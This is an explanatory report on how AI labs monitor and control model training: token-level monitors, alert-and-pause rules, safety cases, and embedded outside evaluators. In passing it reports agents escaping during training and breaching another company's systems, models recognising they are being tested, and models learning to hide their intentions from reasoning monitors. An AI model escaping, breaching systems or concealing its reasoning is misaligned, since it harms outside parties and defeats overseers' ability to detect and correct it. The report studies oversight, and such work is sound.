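Automated monitoring plays a large part in detecting problems. At OpenAI, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious activity to more capable automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors.

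When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached another company's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is not an independent test, because OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring in response to that incident. The September incident is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, successful alerts don't show how many incidents the system misses.

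A pause on one model may also leave the wider loop running. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the decline. That implies the total fell by only about 2%, so researchers had mostly moved their work to other models.

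### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must justify continuing, rather than continue until an incident prompts a pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, at the end of September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

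Some proposals would give automated evaluators more power to stop a run. A high-priority alert would contact a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. An automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic decision to continue, because a false alarm mainly wastes time and compute, while a missed problem could cause serious harm.

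Another proposal would keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model could learn to hide its intentions, and the monitors that read its reasoning would become less useful.

By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and external release. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, which makes the review a kind of promotion rule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can disagree with the research teams, but they belong to the same organisation and may rely on the same internal tests.

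Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as the automation index. OpenAI has pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan.

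Embedded evaluators could avoid repeating some of a company's errors by rating the original work records themselves. If they only checked calculations based on the company's ratings, they would inherit any bias in those ratings. They would also need permission to publish enough evidence for others to check their conclusions, and the redactions in METR's report show that this permission is not guaranteed. Anthropic's list of their tasks does not include halting a training run, so the company would still decide whether to continue.
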